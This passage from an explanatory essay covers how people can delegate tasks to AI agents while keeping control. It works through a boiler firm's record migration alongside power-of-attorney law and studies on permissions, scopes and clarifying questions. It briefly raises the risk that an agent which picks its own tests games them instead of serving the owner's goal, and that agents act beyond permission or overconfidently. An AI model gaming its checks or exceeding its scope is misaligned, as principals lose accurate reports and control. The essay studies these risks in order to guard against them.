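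The burden of granting powers expressly also depends on how often people have to do it. The owner of the boiler firm might sign one power of attorney in her life, so writing nine initials is little trouble, but she might delegate 30 tasks to agents in a week, and a similar form for each would soon become a nuisance. The EU rules apply to everyday actions, and they are the ones that exempt small, repeated and familiar payments. An express-permission rule for AI agents would have to be limited to acts that most tasks don't involve, or let one permission last for many tasks.

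### What an AI agent doesn't owe

The law can allow a power of attorney to grant broad ordinary authority because the attorney has duties the principal can't waive. Under section 114 of the Act, he must follow her reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within his authority. Unless the document provides otherwise, he must be loyal and careful and keep records. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) makes record-keeping compulsory and requires an attorney to sign a statement of his duties before using a durable power, which continues if the principal loses capacity. If he breaches his duties, a court can review his conduct and make him pay.

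These duties cover cases the principal never thought about. Suppose an attorney with a general power to sell real estate sells the principal's house to his cousin for a tenth of its value. Although the transaction is called a sale, a court could find that he acted in bad faith or against the principal's interests. Without such duties, an attorney could easily evade the distinction between selling and giving.

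An AI agent has no money to pay damages, and it does not obviously qualify as an attorney under the Act. An attorney must be a "person", which the Act defines as an individual, a company, a government body or another legal or commercial entity. A principal could presumably appoint a company that uses AI agents, and the company would then owe the duties. An owner who runs an agent herself has no attorney to sue. She may have a claim against the company that made the agent, depending on her contract and the law where she lives, but that is different from being owed a duty of loyalty.

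This is a reason to be careful about copying the Act's list. The drafters could leave the sale of a house among the ordinary powers because the attorney would be accountable for a bad sale. An AI agent may need express permission to sell property or borrow money. However, software can block an agent in advance from using a power it wasn't given, which a document can't do to a dishonest attorney.

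For the boiler firm, the list might match the owner's one-line rule about money, deletions and customers. Her agent would then lack those three powers even if she gave it only a one-sentence instruction to move the records. The agent might still fail to predict that importing a record sends a message, as it might under her own rule. But the customer system can detect when it is about to send three thousand messages. Like the insurer with the power of attorney, it could refuse until someone shows it the owner's express permission.

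## Ways to reduce the effort and keep the decisions with people

Even when a rule withholds a few dangerous powers from an agent, the principal still has to specify the rest of the task. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce that work, but each also moves some decisions from her to software or other people. She stays in charge only if she wouldn't mind losing those decisions.

The most wide-ranging proposal is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind published in February 2026. It describes how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, including through a market where agents find and pay other agents. The paper reports no experiments and relies on argument and comparisons with human organisations.

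### Splitting a task until each part has a test

The paper's rule for dividing work is contract-first decomposition, which forbids handing over a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. It works as follows:

1. The delegator, which may be a person or an agent, considers how critical and complex the task is and how hard its result is to verify.
2. If the result is too subjective, too costly or too complex to verify, the delegator splits the task.
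3. It puts each part to the same test and splits any part that fails.
4. It stops when every part matches a check that somebody can run, such as an automated test.
5. It writes a specification for each part, covering roles, resource limits, how often to report, and what proof of competence it requires.

In the boiler firm's job, making a backup passes at once because software can restore the copy and compare it with the original. Importing the records also passes. Merging duplicates fails because no test can tell whether two J. Smiths at one address are a father and son or one man entered twice. The delegator can split off the records that match in every field, but someone who knows the family has to decide the rest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would mark such parts for a person, and it expects highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, to need a person who states her preferences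 and comments on drafts.

Having an agent split a job into parts saves the principal that work and much of the checking. But the agent then also chooses the tests, and it may work to pass them instead of meeting the principal's goal. Matching totals show that every record arrived, but not that the owner wanted customers from fifteen years ago. The job can also go wrong even if every part passes its test, for instance if the engineers start using the new system before the service histories are in it.

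The procedure adds work of its own, which the paper calls delegation overhead: negotiating, drawing up the contract, verifying the result, and the computing that all this takes. For a small task, this overhead can exceed what the task is worth. The paper therefore sets a "complexity floor", below which tasks that are short, predictable and not critical skip the procedure. It gives no figure for the floor, and whoever sets it decides which tasks nobody will specify. An agent that doesn't know about the welcome messages could easily put the import below the floor. A critical job may also be split into thirty parts that each look trivial, so the floor ought to depend on the whole job.

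Thorough verification is also expensive, and the paper warns that safety could become a "luxury good". If full checks added €20 to each job, an owner who delegated 30 jobs a week would pay about €31,000 a year. She might choose the unverified service, while a large company could afford the checks. Competition makes this worse, since an agent that skips checks can charge less. The paper proposes a minimum level of reliability for every user and compulsory checks for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions and work with health data.

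### Friction that follows the risk

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes that interfaces let routine work run without interruption, but require the person to write a justification or step in when the system meets more uncertainty or something nobody anticipated. It proposes a similar approach to permissions. An agent may hold standing permission for routine, reversible work, but in fields such as health care it gets access only for the task at hand, and sometimes only after a person approves. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent may pass on only the permissions that part needs.

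Software decides which prompts matter, and the person answers only those. Yan's experiment with a simulated day of email, travel and shopping roughly tested this arrangement. For 44 participants, a language model first reviewed the agent's 18 actions, let eight through and passed ten to the person. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants still approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to answer all 18 prompts. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that having fewer prompts led people to review the remaining ones more carefully. The prompts did not ask for a justification, so that part of the proposal remains untested.

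The filter in the experiment did well on a scripted day, but elsewhere the measure of uncertainty may be its weak point because, as the DeepMind paper notes, AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent with no information about the welcome messages would not be uncertain about them, so it would run the import with the fewest checks where the owner needs the most. It is easier to establish whether an action can be undone than how sure the agent should be. The paper requires explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions, which would probably protect the owner better than a measure of uncertainty, provided that something in the system recognises that the import sends messages.

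### Software that predicts a person's permissions

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to learn how people answer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, each participant decided whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". In five scenarios, the researchers included data that the task did not need.

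They then built a predictor around a language model. It received a participant's earlier answers, age, education, gender and statements about privacy and AI, along with suggestions drawn from the answers of people who had chosen similarly. The table shows how well it predicted answers it had not seen, given different numbers of the participant's earlier queries. One query could involve several pieces of data.

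| Earlier queries available | Correct predictions | Wrongly allowed, among requests the person refused | Wrongly refused, among requests the person allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

A few past queries raise accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The accuracy with no history is less impressive than it looks, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time. The predictor is still more useful, because such a program would never refuse anything.

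Suppose the owner's agent makes 100 requests for customer data in the same proportions, and she would allow 69 and refuse 31. With the longest history, the predictor wrongly refuses about ten and wrongly allows about five. The wrong refusals waste some of her time, but the wrong permissions send data where she would not have allowed it, and she can't get it back. If a single job involves three requests she would refuse, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39 per cent.

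Wu and colleagues' predictor is more accurate if it answers only when it is confident. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4 per cent, but it answers only about a quarter of the requests and leaves the rest to the person. The researchers expect a real system to involve the user in this way, and to let her revoke permissions and correct mistakes.

The tests also left out the requests on which people most clearly wanted a say, those where they told the assistant to ask again next time. On average, participants gave a lasting answer, "always" or "never", to about 45 per cent of requests for data that the task needed. The predictor's accuracy also varied between participants. It made no mistakes for about one in eight, but it was right 49 per cent of the time for one who shared freely about travel and health and tended to refuse in finance and shopping. The predictor tends to be least accurate for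 people who draw sharp distinctions, and they have the most use for control.

Even a perfect predictor would only repeat people's choices, and participants often shared more than they needed to. Only 18.7 per cent made the appropriate choice on at least 90 per cent of requests. When the predictor has no history of a person's choices, it infers them from her age, education, gender and stated attitudes, so a fifty-year-old woman with a degree gets roughly the answer the model predicts for such women. By the standard of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this prediction does not track her reasons, even if it often matches them.

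### Scopes that the agent drafts

A predictor reduces approval prompts but not the effort of specification. A more direct approach is to let software write the limits and have the person confirm them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that 12 of the 21 systems it surveyed try to reduce what users must specify. Six let people write their limits in ordinary language, five infer the limits from context, typically the request itself, and one is the predictor by Wu and colleagues. Five of the 12 enforce the limits in ordinary program code, as AP2 requires.

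*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) lists a system called Progent, in which a language model writes rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, and any change that gives the agent more access requires approval. This is a sensible use of effort, because a request for less access can do little harm, while a request to add the firm's email account halfway through a job needs to be justified.

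Researchers have tested Progent for security and for whether agents can still do their work under it. No published experiment seems to have measured whether people notice errors in a drafted scope when asked to confirm it. The nearest evidence is mixed. Claude Code's users reject many of the plans they see, but the data analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly chose the method their agent favoured. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues picked out the data they thought each task required before deciding what to share. They shared unnecessary data about 78 per cent of the time when they believed the task required it, and refused to share it in 62.5 per cent of cases when they recognised it as unnecessary.

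This suggests that software drafting a scope should mark which parts come from the principal's own notes and which are its guesses. Leaving a blank instead of guessing would be better still, because the principal has to decide something to fill it in. If she leaves it empty, it should grant nothing, as with the powers on an American power of attorney.

### Rules that carry over to the next task

Standing rules save people from making the same decision repeatedly. An owner who decides once that no agent may message customers doesn't have to decide it again for the next thirty jobs. She keeps the decision as long as the rule allows or forbids the action outright. In Yan's experiment, most rules told the agent to ask instead, and people then approved most of the requests. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with standing rules, participants had approved 133 themselves,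 and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without interrupting anyone, but they also blocked 11 actions that the assigned tasks required. Three of the four categories contained both kinds of action, so no single answer suited everything in them. In the fourth, private information, every action in the simulated day was unrequested. Choosing "never" there would not have blocked anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants, who could not have known this in advance, chose "ask".

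Yan suggests that interfaces show people sample actions before they choose a rule and estimate how often "ask" would interrupt them. Another suggestion is that the system watch for repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule. If the owner has approved four messages to the same parts supplier, it could offer to allow messages to that supplier and keep asking about everyone else. This gives her a useful rule she would not have written on her own, but it also bases future permissions on her past approvals, including those she clicked without reading. Yan cites a test with simulated users of Janus, a tool that converts single decisions into broader rules. In that test, a rule that suited one case sometimes failed to fit a later one.

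A rule such as "never delete anything" is clear to the owner, but software must still work out which tools delete things. Yan had a language model classify 120 tools that three people had already labelled, and then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11 per cent but raised needless interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. Yan had picked many of the tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so the rate of misses in everyday use is probably lower. Even so, Yan concludes that the classifier can't serve as a security boundary on its own.

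### Questions worth asking

An agent can also start with most of the specification unwritten and ask about the parts that matter when it reaches them, but it has to judge which parts those are. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent weigh the expected gain from an answer against the mental effort the question requires of the user. It contrasts this with the common method of asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores how much is at stake.

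In the simple case where the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the user's effort in answering. Suppose an answer takes the owner one minute. If the agent is 80 per cent sure which of two phone numbers is current, and a wrong number would waste ten minutes of an engineer's time, the expected loss is two minutes, so it should ask. If it were 97 per cent sure, the expected loss would be about 20 seconds, so it should proceed without asking. Now suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the owner won't mind the welcome messages, but a mistake would mean forty hours of calls from puzzled customers. The expected loss is two hours, so it should ask. An agent that asked only when it was less than 90 per cent sure would have asked about the phone number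 at 80 per cent and sent the messages without asking.

A question is useful only if its answer could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Ask2Decide, based on this idea. The agent has to produce a plan from a brief and a set of records, while a simulated operator holds notes that the agent hasn't seen and answers only questions about a specific object. Each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan might be if a given note stayed hidden, and nobody has to judge by eye which questions were good. The benchmark also deliberately includes notes that don't change the best plan, so an agent that asks about everything gains nothing from some of its questions.

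The owner still gives the answers, but the agent estimates *L*. If it counts only her time, it will leave out the customers' annoyance. And if it sets *q* to zero because it doesn't know about the welcome messages, it won't ask, however large *L* is.

### The customer records under a combined design

These methods fail in different cases, which is a reason to combine them. Suppose the boiler firm's owner uses an agent with standing rules, a drafted scope with blanks, contract-first decomposition and questions that pass the test above. The agent finds 60 records that look like duplicates. Forty are the letting agency's flats, which share one phone number. Sixteen match another record except for the spelling of a street. The other four share an address with another record but have a different surname.

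| Matter | What the agent does | What the owner does | Her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, deletions, messages to customers | Works within her rules | Sets three firm rules, once for all jobs | 3, reused |
| Which customers to move, and by when | Leaves both blank in the draft | Fills them in | 2 |
| How to split the job and test each part | Decides | Can look at the list | 0 |
| Sixteen records with misspelt streets | Merges them in the new system | Can reverse it from the old database | 0 |
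| Forty flats with one phone number | Asks one question | Says they are separate customers | 1 |
| Four addresses with two surnames | Asks about each | Answers | 4 |
| Notice to customers | Drafts it | Corrects and sends it | 1 |
| Closing the old database | Reports the test results | Closes it herself | 1 |

She makes 12 decisions the first time and nine in a later job of the same kind. Checking every step herself would have taken 60 decisions for the duplicates alone. Most of the 12 need only a few words, and filling in two blanks takes perhaps two minutes, so even someone who underrates the risk of an open-ended mandate might do it.

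The count doesn't include decisions the agent made without telling her, such as which tests to run and whether a misspelt street was worth a question. If two of the sixteen records belong to a landlord whose two streets have almost the same spelling, she will find out when an engineer goes to the wrong house. She can still correct the error from the old database if she hasn't closed it. The firm rule on messages covers the worst case without relying on the agent to notice anything, but only if the customer system enforces it. Nobody seems to have tested a combination like this one, and its parts could interfere with each other. For example, an owner who has answered five sensible questions may be more willing to accept whatever the agent drafts next.

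### The person who only confirms

Defenders of effort can reply that this owner mostly reacts, since the agent finds the questions and prepares the options, and she picks one. After a few years of this, she may stop forming goals of her own and want whatever the agent offers. The number of decisions she makes would then be a poor measure of her control.

Some evidence supports the worry. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle example actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the group with standing rules had answered "never" for an action and later saw a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. The session took about 11 minutes. Since that group felt as much in control as the others, an owner who was losing control might not notice.

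Other findings suggest that people don't simply follow the assistant. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 32 per cent of participants did not answer "never" to any request when the assistant asked only for data it needed. That share fell to 21 per cent when it also asked for data it didn't need, so some noticed the mistakes and pushed back. The knowledge workers in the Microsoft experiment also kept stating clearer goals after the prompts to do so had stopped. Asking people what they want, with blanks to fill in and questions to answer rather than text to confirm, may get them to use an ability they don't use when given a finished draft.

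All of these studies lasted between a few minutes and a few days. They show people giving way on a particular choice, but losing the habit of having aims is different and could take years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when machines take over routine work, people handle only the difficult cases, without the practice that used to prepare them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* draws on this argument and adds that junior staff learn judgment from the same routine tasks that agents will take first. The boiler firm's assistant might never learn which customers matter if he never has to decide whom to move.

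Its remedies deliberately bring back some effort. The system would occasionally give a person a task that an agent could do more efficiently, and before approving a plan, experts would write out their reasons or list the ways it might fail. The owner could do something similar by specifying one job in ten from scratch before she looks at the agent's draft, then comparing the two versions. At 30 jobs a week and 15 minutes per specification, this would take her 45 minutes a week. If the versions match more closely every month, the agent may have learned what she wants, or she may have learned to ask for what it usually proposes. To get some idea of which, she could ask a colleague who doesn't use the agent to specify the same job.
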